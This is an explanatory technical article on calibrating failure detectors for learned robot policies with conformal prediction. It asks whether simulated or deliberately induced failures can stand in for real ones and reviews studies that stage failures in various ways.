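# Whether simulated or deliberately induced robot failures can stand in for real failures in calibration

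## What it means to calibrate a failure detector on failures

A robot failure detector is a program that monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the attempt appears to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or a person can step in. The robots discussed here are controlled by learned policies, which are programs, usually neural networks trained on human demonstrations, that turn camera images and other inputs into robot actions. People who rely on a detector want to know what share of failures it will miss, but measuring that share requires failures, which are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that generating failures would often endanger the robot and its environment, and that a robot in the real world can fail in a vast number of ways. Researchers therefore often stage failures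 by disturbing a physical robot or by running the policy in a simulator. It is an open question whether an error rate measured on staged failures also holds for failures that nobody arranged.

### Rollouts, scores and thresholds

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) set three mugs on a table and had a robot arm try to pick one up. At each of five steps, the policy received an image from a camera on the arm's wrist and output a small movement. The gripper closed at the last step. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, failed if the arm did not lift the mug or if the gripper pressed on it with more than 20 newtons of force before grasping.

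The detector was a second neural network that used the camera images to compute a probability that the rollout would fail. It raised an alarm when this probability went above 0.5. The probability is an example of a failure score, a number that is higher when the rollout looks more likely to fail, and 0.5 is the threshold. In 30 trials of one policy on the physical arm, seven rollouts failed and the detector missed one of them, so the miss rate was 1 in 7. Three of the 23 successful rollouts set off an alarm, a false alarm rate of 3 in 23. A lower threshold would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. With only seven failures, the observed miss rate is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 50%.

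The miss rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector gives no warning. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that if a policy fails in a share β of its rollouts and the warning system misses at most a share ε of those failures, then at most εβ of all rollouts end in failure without a warning. For a policy that fails one time in five, a 5% miss rate means one failure without a warning per hundred rollouts.

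### Exchangeability and the rank rule

Calibrating a failure detector means using labelled rollouts held out from training to choose its threshold or certify its error rate. The dominant method in this field is conformal calibration, which sets the threshold at a certain rank among the scores of the calibration rollouts. Scores from successive moments of a rollout depend on each other, so researchers usually reduce each rollout to a single number, such as its highest failure score, and compare whole rollouts.

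The method assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration rollouts and the new rollout does not change their joint probability. If someone shuffled the records of twenty exchangeable attempts at lifting a mug, nothing in the records would help a reader guess which attempt came last. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. New mugs, different lighting or a bumped camera between calibration and use can break it. When the condition holds and no two scores are equal, the new rollout's score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The guarantees below rest on this fact and need no other assumptions about the robot, the policy or the detector.

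Most failure detectors are calibrated on successful rollouts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a detector for a surgical robot on 19 successes per task, with a target false alarm rate α of 5%. The method sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 19, this is rank 19, the highest score. A new success sets off an alarm only if its score exceeds all 19, and the chance that it ranks highest of the 20 is 1 in 20. The "+ 1" accounts for including the new rollout in the ranking. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction from its detector's threshold and accordingly describes its error level as approximate.

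This argument does not involve failures, so it cannot bound the miss rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) states that calibration on successes does not guarantee the detection of failures, and Römer and colleagues say the same of their own bound. Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to the same calibration rollouts for several scores, and the miss rates varied widely. Their main score missed 4.4% of 320 failures with a wrist camera and 53.8% with a fixed camera. Another score, the spread among the model's predictions from the fixed camera, missed 98.4%. In all three cases, the measured false alarm rate was under 5%.

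To bound misses, one turns the rule round and applies it to failures:

1. Collect n failed rollouts and sort their scores upwards.
2. Choose the tolerated miss rate ε, and let k be the whole part of ε(n + 1).
3. Raise an alarm whenever a score is at or above the k-th smallest of the n scores.

The detector misses a new failure only if the failure's score is below the k-th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. If the new failure is exchangeable with the n calibration failures, it is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places, so the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1). This is at most ε because k is at most ε(n + 1). Ties can only lower the probability. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, proved a bound of this kind for warning systems.

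With 19 failures and ε = 5%, ε(n + 1) = 0.05 × 20 = 1, so k = 1 and the threshold is the lowest failure score in the set. The detector misses a new failure only if that failure scores lower than all 19, which happens with probability 1/20. With 18 failures, k would be 0 and there would be no score to use as a threshold, so the only way to guarantee a 5% miss rate would be to raise an alarm on every rollout. With 99 failures, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The guaranteed miss rate is still 5%, but one failure with an unusually low score can't by itself pull the threshold down into the range of ordinary successes.

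The bound of k/(n + 1) holds on average over random draws of the calibration set, but not for every draw. Farid and colleagues stress that many individual detectors can violate the bound even when the average satisfies it. This matters to a team that has one calibration set and one detector.

If the 19 failures in the calibration set are independent, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. This happens exactly when none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of failures, which has probability 0.95^19. By the same reasoning, the true rate exceeds 10% for about one calibration set in seven. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, in general, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a stronger guarantee with two parameters, an error rate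 and a level of confidence that the particular calibration set achieves it. With the threshold still at the lowest score, 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% requires 59 failures instead of 19. Real failures are scarce enough that this difference may determine whether a laboratory uses them at all.

### Induced or natural, simulated or physical

The common contrast between "simulated" and "real" failures combines two separate distinctions. A failure is induced if somebody deliberately caused it, and natural otherwise. It also happens either in simulation or on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues tested their detector on failures of all four combinations, from tasks such as picking up a needle and inserting a shunt (a small tube).

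| | In simulation | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The policy drops the needle (80 failures of this and three other kinds) | The policy misaligns the shunt during insertion (10 failures) |
| Induced | The experimenters impose a velocity on the needle so that it slips (160 failures, including other interventions) | The experimenters restrain the tissue that the robot is meant to pull back (70 failures, including other interventions) |

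Whether a failure is simulated and whether it is induced are separate questions, and conflating them hides what may go wrong. An experiment on a physical robot has real camera images and real friction, but if a person tugs at the tissue, the person still chose the failure. When the policy drops a needle in simulation, it makes the mistake unprompted, but the images and contact forces are approximations. Induced failures also differ in how much they leave to the policy. Huang and colleagues produced some dropped rings by overriding the gripper to open it, which dictates the failure, whereas starting the needle in an unusual position only makes the scene harder for the policy.

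A failure is staged if it is induced, simulated or both. In the surgical study, 310 of the 320 failures were staged. The other ten come closest to the failures an operator cares about, but even these occurred in test sessions on synthetic materials rather than in the robot's ordinary use.

### The question in terms of P and Q

Let P be the distribution of real failures, meaning natural failures on the physical robot in ordinary use, and let Q be the distribution of staged failures in the calibration set. For a threshold t, let M_P(t) be the share of failures from P that score below t, and let M_Q(t) be the share from Q. These are the miss rates at t for real and staged failures.

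Applying the rank rule to staged failures yields a threshold t for which M_Q(t) is at most ε on average. But the operator needs a bound on M_P(t), so we need to know how M_P(t) relates to M_Q(t).

Staged failures can look quite different from real ones and still work for calibration, provided their scores fall in the same range, because the detector only compares scores with the threshold. The guarantee also holds if real failures tend to score higher than staged ones. In that case M_P(t) is below M_Q(t), so the threshold is lower than necessary and causes more false alarms. The danger is that some real failures score lower than the staged ones. Suppose 19 staged failures all score above 0.7, so that the threshold is just above that value, while a fifth of real failures never score above 0.6. The detector will then miss at least 20% of real failures despite a nominal guarantee of 5%, and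 the problem will not be visible in the calibration set.

Sorting failures into modes, such as dropped objects and misplaced ones, shows where such a gap can come from. If mode j makes up a share p_j of real failures and the detector misses a share m_j(t) of that mode, then

M_P(t) = p_1 m_1(t) + p_2 m_2(t) + …

and M_Q(t) is a sum of the same form with the staged shares and the staged miss rates in their place. Staged drops may be easier to detect than real drops, which changes the m_j. Or the staged set may hold too few misplacements, or none, which changes the p_j. Imagine a detector that misses 5% of drops and 40% of misplacements, whether staged or real. Calibration on drops alone would certify 5%. If half of the real failures were misplacements, the true miss rate would be 22.5%, although every staged drop was a perfect likeness of a real one.

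### Training on staged failures and calibrating on them

Staged failures can be used at two points in building a detector, with very different requirements at each. Some detectors learn their score from examples of failure. *SAFE* (2025), for instance, describes a detector that takes the internal features of a robot policy and learns from both successful and failed rollouts to output a single number for the likelihood of failure. Staged failures in the training data can be crude or exaggerated, and in any proportions, as long as they help the score separate failures from successes.

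The rank rule allows this freedom because its proof works for any score. Suppose unrealistic training failures lead to a poor score, one that gives many real failures the same values as successes. Calibration on real failures would then set a low threshold, and the detector would raise many false alarms, but the bound on misses would still hold. If the failures in the calibration set are unrepresentative, however, the detector may look excellent, with few false alarms, while its bound applies to a population of failures that will never occur in use.

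In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added staged rollouts to the training data, the calibration data or both. They produced these rollouts by rerunning policies with distractor objects, clutter and reworded instructions. Adding them to the training data alone raised the detector's F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy on a physical robot. The gain is modest, since a detector that always raised an alarm would have reached 0.77, but it can be established on test rollouts without assuming exchangeability. For calibration, they write that conformal guarantees rely on the calibration rollouts being representative of deployment, and they do not assume that their perturbed rollouts are exchangeable with the original ones. They also set the threshold using only the successful rollouts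 in the calibration set, so even if those matched deployment exactly, the guarantee would cover false alarms but not missed failures.

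## The case for calibrating on staged failures

The first reason to stage failures is that a bound on missed failures has to be calibrated on failed rollouts, and a team is likely to record few of them on a physical robot.

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses 80 recordings of a two-armed industrial robot that picks up a reel, passes it to its other arm and places it on a stack. Of these recordings, 35 contain a failure: 12 missed pickups, 13 slips and 10 drops during the handover. Training used 29 of the 35. With the remaining six, the rank rule cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 7, even with the threshold at the lowest score. Even all 35 would be fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 5%.

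Collecting more failures is slow. A policy that fails once in 20 attempts needs about 1,180 attempts to produce 59 failures, and a better policy needs more. Updating the policy may also force the team to start again, because failures of the old version may not be exchangeable with failures of the new one. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, say that collecting failures by running policies is time-consuming and unsafe, and note that most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) treats the need for failure data as a serious practical obstacle and presents a detector that learns without any, which avoids the shortage in training but not in calibration.

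Simulated failures are quicker to collect than real ones. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 30,000 simulated attempts to pick up and place an object in under 14 hours on one workstation, and 12,851 of them failed.

### Labels, onset times and physics

A late alarm is of little use, so teams often want to know how many failures set off an alarm in time. To measure this, they need to know when each failure began. With natural failures, someone has to work this out from the video. Santhosh and colleagues had language models propose the start and end of each failure, reviewed only part of the test labels by hand, and corrected or excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms. When researchers cause the failure, they know when they intervened. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a failure injector that can shut down a motor, loosen a joint or jam the gripper at any chosen point in a movement.

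However, the time of the intervention is not always the time of a failure. *DenseReward* (2026) includes collisions after which the robot recovers and finishes the task. The success or failure label must therefore be based on the outcome, which a simulator can check automatically. Kim counted an attempt as a success only if the object came to rest within 3 cm of its target.

There is a deeper argument for staging, which applies when researchers change the conditions of an attempt and leave the policy to act. Suppose they clutter a table on purpose and run the policy on the physical robot. What happens next does not depend on why the clutter is there. The rollout has the same distribution as one in which a colleague happened to leave the same objects in the same places. Let F_c(t) be the share of failures under condition c that score below the threshold t, and let p_c and q_c be the shares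 of real and staged failures that occur under that condition. Then

M_P(t) = p_1 F_1(t) + p_2 F_2(t) + …

M_Q(t) = q_1 F_1(t) + q_2 F_2(t) + …

The F terms are the same in both lines, so the miss rates for staged and real failures can differ only because the conditions occur in different proportions. A team can avoid this problem by choosing a threshold that keeps F_c(t) below ε for each condition. The miss rate then stays below ε for any mixture of those conditions. This requires a full calibration set for each condition, which is rarely feasible with natural failures but may be feasible with staged ones.

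The argument assumes that the policy controls the robot throughout, that the robot is either the physical one or a faithful simulation of it, and that the staged conditions include the ones the robot will meet. Most staging methods were designed to produce training data rather than for calibration, and they fail to meet at least one of these assumptions.

### Perturbing successful trajectories

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, built a tool called FailGen that turns successful demonstrations in a simulator into failures. It relies on RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks whose scripted demonstrations pass through a series of keyframes, such as the pose at which the gripper closes on an object. FailGen works as follows:

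1. Pick a task, one of its keyframes and one of seven failure modes.
2. Alter the script accordingly. For a slip, the gripper opens again shortly after closing. For a misplaced movement, the keyframe shifts to one side. For a wrong object, the arm goes to a different object with the same relative pose.
3. Run the altered script and use the simulator's success check to find out whether the task fails.
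4. Repeat for all keyframes and failure modes, and save the settings that lead to failure.

Duan and colleagues chose the seven modes after reviewing existing robot datasets and the rollouts of learned policies. They ran FailGen on 79 tasks to produce about 49,000 image-question pairs, which they used to train a vision-language model, a neural network that answers written questions about images. They also tested the model on failures that FailGen staged in another simulator, ManiSkill, but they did not use the staged failures for calibration.

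The simulator computes how a dropped object falls, but a script controls the arm. This matters for calibration because some detectors, including the one in *SAFE*, read the policy's internal features. A scripted rollout has none, so these detectors cannot score it. One could feed the recorded images to a policy afterwards, but the recorded actions would still come from the script.

Duan and colleagues report that their model, AHA, beat the next best model, GPT-4o with worked examples in its prompt, by 10.3% across several metrics and datasets, including real-world failures. But Pacaud and colleagues list an accuracy of 64% for AHA and 80% for GPT-4o on RoboFail, a set of failures that people produced by operating a robot remotely. They took the 64% from the original AHA paper and the 80% from their own run, so the comparison is loose. They suggest that training only on simulated perturbations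 limited how well AHA transferred to real robots.

The GuardianFail dataset combines simulated and real recordings. For the simulated ones, its developers alter the actions in one step of an RLBench task, so that the gripper fails to close, misses the object, picks the wrong one or leaves it in the wrong place. For the real recordings, from the BridgeDataV2 dataset, they keep the robot's movements and either rewrite the instruction so that it no longer matches what the robot did, or replace the final image with the initial one so that nothing seems to have happened. They considered using image editing to make failed versions of the real recordings but judged current models physically unreliable.

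These altered real recordings have authentic pixels, but no robot failed in them. They still proved useful for training. Pacaud and colleagues compared a vision-language model before and after training on different parts of the data:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
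| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

The figures are accuracies on real images. UR5-Fail is the most relevant of the three test sets because half of it comes from a learned policy running on a physical arm, with people labelling each step as a success or failure. The other half tests whether the model can spot faulty written plans. Simulated failures alone made almost no difference to accuracy on UR5-Fail and lowered it by nine points on RoboVQA.

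Pacaud and colleagues also had the trained model judge whether each step of a physical robot's task had succeeded, and the robot could retry up to three times. Over three tasks, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a checker and in 44 of 60 with one. When people moved or swapped objects during the attempt, it succeeded in 9 of 60 without the checker and 38 of 60 with it. With an off-the-shelf version of the same model as the checker, success in undisturbed attempts fell to 28 of 60, so the training on staged failures made a difference. But these success rates aren't enough to calculate the checker's miss rate.

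Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, rely entirely on altered instructions. They pair a recording of a robot successfully lifting a red block with the instruction to lift the blue one. After training on such pairs from one simulator, their model detected 89% of 400 failures that they made in another simulator by following the FailGen procedure. The test included no successes, so it could not measure false alarms, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. On real recordings, half of them with mismatched instructions, the version trained only in simulation was right 62% of the time with two camera views, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining its final classification layers on real recordings raised this to 74%.

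Altering an instruction creates failures in which the robot does something sensible that nobody asked for, but it cannot reproduce failures such as a slipping grip. If these staged failures were used for calibration, the F terms in the argument above would describe the detector's scores on perfectly executed movements, and there is little reason to expect a failed grasp to produce the same scores.

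### Moving recorded failures into new scenes

Santhosh and colleagues start from failures that a physical robot has had. Their method uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what a camera will see when a robot makes a given movement. They fine-tune the world model on recordings of their robot succeeding and failing. Then they select a recording of a failure, the donor, and one of a success, the host, that match at the same step of the task. They splice the donor's movement into the host's and have the world model generate a video from the host's opening image. If the robot let go of a reel too early in the donor recording, the generated video may show a reel of another colour dropping onto a different part of the table.

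The same movement may not cause the same failure in a new scene, so the labels depend on what the generated video shows. Santhosh and colleagues generated 108 clips from 27 donors, using two hosts per donor and two random seeds per pair, and selected 75 that contained a failure. The intended failure occurred in 69 of these, and a different one occurred in the other six.

They then trained one detector on 66 real recordings and another on the same recordings plus the 75 generated clips. They tested both on 74 recordings from a separate session on the physical robot, of which 41 were clean and 33 contained a total of 36 failure intervals. A detector got credit for each interval in which it raised an alarm.

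| Training data | Failure intervals detected | Average precision | Clean recordings with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task-specific training | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real recordings | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision measures how well a score ranks moments of failure above other moments across all thresholds, and its best value is 1. The generated clips seem to have helped on every measure, but the sample is small. Suppose the detector with generated data caught every interval the other caught, plus five more. If the two detectors were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would arise by chance one time in 16. The two also differed in the number of training updates and the mix of examples, and Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

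They repeated the comparison with two general vision-language models on three tasks from ViFailback, another dataset of real recordings. The share of failures that the smaller model caught rose from 82.5% to 96.7% on a task with a drawer and a can, but stayed at 53.3% on a task that involved placing a vial and a test tube in a rack.

In the industrial test, Santhosh and colleagues calibrated on real recordings rather than the generated clips. They set each alarm threshold by choosing the value with the best F1 over individual frames in 14 recordings, six of which contained failures. The 75 generated clips would have given a much larger sample of failures, but a less independent one, because they come from only 23 donors and clips with the same donor share a movement. The rank rule would count them as 75 separate failures, although they are closer to 23 failures, each repeated in several settings.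 Adding more hosts would not solve this, because it would add no new movements, and a new failure on the robot would have its own.

### Adding noise to actions

A simpler way to stage failures is to add random noise to the robot's movements. *DenseReward* applies a small random disturbance to the joints at every time step. *FailSafe* (2025) disturbs chosen stages of a simulated task, with shifts of the gripper's position and rotations of up to one radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) adds noise to the gripper's horizontal position around important moments. It then generates a video of the result with a world model and checks each clip for the intended failure and for visual distortions. All three use the results to train models that, for instance, estimate progress or suggest corrections.

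Adding noise while a learned policy is running keeps more of the policy's own behaviour than a script does. The policy reacts to the result of each disturbed movement, so the eventual failure comes partly from its own actions. The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. The policy may correct every small disturbance and rarely fail, while heavy noise may make the arm shake in a way that it never would in ordinary use. That shaking may be easier for a detector to spot than the policy's own mistakes.

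Adding noise to the commands is also a poor way to imitate broken hardware. *Failing Gracefully* criticizes other work for this and instead changes the properties of the motors, joints and sensors. A jammed gripper then stays jammed whatever the policy does, as it would on a physical robot.

### Searching a simulator for failing scenes

Researchers can also leave the robot's actions alone and look for scenes in which it fails. Kim describes each scene by eight quantities, including the object's mass, size and friction, the number of obstacles and the amount of error in the arm's joint positions. The search has two stages:

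1. Spread 20,000 attempts evenly over the possible values, 10,000 for each of two robot arms.
2. Divide the range of each continuous quantity into ten bins, keep the bins in which one of the arms, a Franka Panda, succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and run 10,000 more attempts with that arm in the region where they overlap.

The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of attempts in the first stage and 63.9% in the second, so the second stage, a focused search for the boundary between success and failure, found fewer failures per attempt. Kim fitted a formula to the results that predicts the risk of failure from a description of the scene, before the robot moves. The area under its ROC curve, which measures how well it separates failures from successes, was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim did not use the failures to calibrate a detector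 that watches the rollout.

Such a search is attractive for calibration because the controller runs undisturbed and the simulator determines the outcome. It also produces varied failures. Of the Franka arm's failures, 38.1% were timeouts, 26.6% lost grips, 20.4% collisions and 14.9% missed grasps. However, these shares depend on which conditions the search covered, and a search aimed at failures can favour the kinds that are easiest to find. *RoboMD* extends this approach by training a second program, through trial and error in simulation, to find conditions in which a policy fails.

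Kim's search used a scripted controller. With learned policies, the choice of simulator mattered a great deal. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a robot policy from Nvidia, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 97.65% of attempts there. In 68 scenes in a different simulator, all of which the scripted controller completed, the same policy failed every time by missing the grasp.

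Kim attributes the drop to differences in image rendering, contact physics, objects and scene layout. Because the objects and layouts changed along with the simulator, the experiment does not show how much the simulator alone contributed. The result is still a warning for anyone who calibrates on simulated failures. Those 68 failures would be more than enough for the rank rule at a 5% miss rate, but they are all of one kind, and their cause appears to be the move between simulated environments, which a robot on a factory floor will never make.

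### Rerunning the policy under changed conditions

The study by Rajaprakash and colleagues comes closest to the argument from physics. They changed the scene or the instruction and reran the policy, sometimes on a physical robot. Their visual changes included a toy or a marker pen as a distraction, a cluttered table, a black or white background and unfamiliar objects. They asked ChatGPT to reword the instructions, so that "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" might become "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". On the physical robot, they also combined both kinds of change and tried some instructions with negations.

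Each changed condition produces a new rollout, with new actions and internal features, that may succeed or fail. The policies were π0 and π0-FAST, which take camera images and a written instruction as input. For π0 on the physical arm, the calibration pool contained 14 successes and 28 failures under the original conditions, and 9 successes and 21 failures under changed ones.

Rajaprakash and colleagues used the detector from *SAFE*, which computes a failure score with a small network called the probe and has a threshold that varies over time. They compared four configurations, with staged rollouts in the probe's training data, the calibration data, both or neither.

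Only successful rollouts set the threshold, so neither the 21 staged failures nor the 28 failures under the original conditions affected it. At each moment, the threshold is a typical score for the successes plus a margin that depends on α, the target false alarm rate. The staged rollouts therefore added at most nine successes to the calibration data for π0, and these successes can help the detector tolerate harmless clutter.

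For the test, they used rollouts on the physical arm with larger changes, including new tasks, new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions. The policies acted freely, but experimenters arranged these conditions too, so the test failures are closer to induced failures than to those of ordinary use. The table gives averages over values of α from 10% to 90% and over 30 random seeds:

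| Staged rollouts in | F1, π0 | F1, π0-FAST | ROC area, π0 | ROC area, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Training only | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| (Alarm on every rollout) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from adding staged rollouts to the training data. Adding them only to the calibration data brought little. For π0, a detector that raised an alarm on every rollout would have scored higher than all four configurations. Such a detector catches every failure, and the share of its alarms that are correct equals the share p of rollouts that fail, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). An F1 of 0.73 for this detector implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. Nobody would want to use it, since the robot could never finish a task, but the comparison shows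 how many failures the others missed. With α at 10%, the configuration with staged rollouts in both the training and calibration data had an F1 of 0.30. At a failure rate of 58%, this corresponds to catching between 18% and 31% of failures, whatever the false alarm rate. The conversion is rough because 0.30 is an average over seeds, but a miss rate of around 70% or more is far above what an operator would accept.

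An ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest to its lowest value. A detector that guesses at random has an area of 0.5 under the full curve. Rajaprakash and colleagues, however, compute the two rates only at their chosen values of α and take the area under those points. If the false alarm rate never gets near 100%, this area leaves out the rest of the curve. A detector that guesses at random and reaches a false alarm rate of 70% would have an area of 0.7²/2, or about 0.25, so an area of 0.26 does not mean that a detector is worse than chance. A detector that raises an alarm on every rollout at every α gives a single point, and its area is therefore zero.

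Adding staged rollouts to the calibration data changes only the threshold, not the probe or its scores. A conventional ROC curve would therefore hardly change, except through the way the threshold varies over time. The gain from calibration for π0, from 0.26 to 0.34, may mean that the thresholds covered a wider range of false alarm rates, with little or no improvement in telling failures from successes.

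In a further experiment, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained the probe entirely in simulation, then calibrated it on rollouts from the physical arm under changed conditions. These physical rollouts set the threshold, although the abstract's term "sim-to-real calibration" could suggest that simulated ones did. On physical test rollouts, this probe had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on physical rollouts. The experiment supports training on simulated failures, but calibration in simulation remains untested.

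More kinds of staging did not reliably help either. When the researchers added changes of lighting, table texture and grammar in simulation, the detectors generally did worse than with distractor objects and rewordings alone. An exception was the ROC area for π0, which the researchers attribute partly to the imbalance between successes and failures in the test set.

Rajaprakash and colleagues write that their method improves the match between calibration and deployment empirically but "does not restore formal conformal exchangeability guarantees under arbitrary deployment shift". They add that the detector may still do badly under changes that the staged rollouts leave out. A threshold based on failures would have the same limits, but it would at least target the miss rate. Their pool for π0 contained 49 staged and unstaged failures on the physical arm. Under the rank rule with ε = 5%, the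 threshold would be the second-lowest of the 49 failure scores, and the detector would miss at most 4% of new failures exchangeable with that pool. They did not test this threshold, so their results don't show how many false alarms it would cause or how many failures it would miss in the test session.

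## The case for relying on real failures alone

A threshold calibrated on staged failures limits the miss rate among new failures staged in the same way. The main objection to using it on a working robot is that the proof of the rank rule assumes the new failure is exchangeable with the calibration failures. If the calibration failures come from one distribution, Q, and the new failure comes from another, P, the proof no longer applies. Any replacement proof would need an assumption that connects P and Q.

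### Why the bound does not transfer

A short construction shows why such an assumption is needed:

1. Take any detector with a threshold t, calibrated on any number of failures from Q.
2. Let U be the set of possible failures whose scores never reach t, and suppose that U is not empty.
3. Let every real failure come from U. The detector then misses all of them, so M_P(t) = 100%.
4. Q is the same as before, and so are the calibration set, the threshold and M_Q(t).

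The staged data would look the same if the detector caught every real failure, so no calculation on staged data alone can distinguish the two cases. Even with a million staged failures, we could estimate M_Q(t) almost exactly, but M_P(t) could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

Although the construction chooses P based on the threshold, P can also be fixed in advance, which is more realistic because a robot's failures do not depend on the threshold. If every failure from P scores lower than every failure from Q, the detector misses all real failures whichever calibration set the team draws.

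The bound can break even if only some real failures lie in U. If a share w of them do, the miss rate is at least w.

The only way to avoid this problem is to use a detector that flags every possible failure, so that U is empty. Such a detector would probably flag most successes too, because some failures look like successes. In the mug experiment by Farid and colleagues, pressing on a mug with more than 20 newtons counted as a failure, and 19 newtons may look much the same as 21 on camera.

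Research on out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs unlike the training data, has reached similar conclusions. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) notes that, without assumptions about such inputs, a model's outputs on them can be arbitrarily bad. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that whether a detector can learn the task depends on which distributions may occur. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a learning method that works when the familiar data occupy a convex region that the unfamiliar data never enter. For robots, Agia writes that guaranteeing failure detection requires either assumptions about the unfamiliar situations or failure data for calibration.

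The construction proves that some link between P and Q is necessary, but it does not show that staged failures are poor substitutes or how large the gap is likely to be. The link could come from the argument from physics in the previous section or from a limit on how far P can differ from Q. Calibrating on real failures is attractive because they come from the same operation as future failures, so nobody has to defend a simulator or a choice of disturbances. This approach still assumes that the operation stays the same.

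### Calibrating on unsafe cases

Luo and colleagues show how few failures such a calibration needs. Their main example is a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. It involves three quantities:

- X is what the system observes now, such as the positions of nearby cars.
- Y is the future that a simulator or prediction model computes from X.
- Z is the future that actually follows if nobody gives a warning.

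A situation is unsafe if its safety score f(Z), such as the distance to the nearest car, falls below a limit f₀. Since Z lies in the future, the warning system has to use a substitute score g(Y), such as the predicted distance. Luo and colleagues collect past pairs of Y and Z, keep those in which the true outcome was unsafe, and rank the new g(Y) among theirs. The system warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past unsafe ones. This is the rank rule with the direction reversed, because here a low score means danger.

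When a simulator supplies only the score and the labels come from real outcomes, its bad predictions cause false alarms, as any poor score would, but don't invalidate the bound on misses. Using a simulator to stage failures is riskier, because its errors change the population of failures that the bound covers.

For the driving experiments, Luo and colleagues used 952 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore in the nuScenes dataset and about 16,000 scenes from the company Lyft. They took Y from Trajectron++, an existing prediction model, and drew one trajectory from each scene to keep the cases independent. They calibrated on 50 to 70 unsafe cases from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Miss rates stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

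Individual splits varied more than these averages suggest. On the Lyft data with ε = 4%, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0019, a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. That is as large as the miss rate itself, though Luo and colleagues consider the variance low. Some of the spread comes from the limited number of unsafe cases in each test set.

The second experiment used a network that uses a 3D image to predict the probability that a robot gripper will pick up an object. This probability served as g(Y).

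| Score | Target miss rate ε | Measured miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Network's prediction | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random numbers | Various | Within the bound | 90–95% |

The random numbers in the last row carry no information about the grasp, so the system can keep misses rare only by warning almost every time.

However, neither experiment used the kind of failures this position calls for. The driving cases occurred naturally on real roads, but they were close approaches, not crashes. Luo and colleagues appear to have calibrated on one trajectory from each of 105 nuScenes scenes. If so, roughly half to two-thirds of those trajectories counted as unsafe. The guarantee covers close approaches as a group, so if crashes made up less than 5% of them, a system could miss every crash and still meet a 5% bound.

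The failed grasps come from DexNet, a dataset of synthetic objects. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), which describes an earlier version, pairs computer-generated 3D images with grasp quality scores calculated from 3D models of the objects. So the 5% miss rate applies to simulated grasp failures and is not a guarantee for a physical gripper.

In both experiments, Luo and colleagues also shuffled the data before splitting them into calibration and test sets. This makes the two sets exchangeable by design, so the results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore would have been a harder test.

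Luo and colleagues point out that a team can collect unsafe cases at a higher rate than they occur in use, because the method ignores safe cases. They tested this by deleting safe examples, which leaves the mix of unsafe ones unchanged. A team that seeks out failures, for instance by driving only at night, also changes that mix, and the guarantee then covers a different population of failures.

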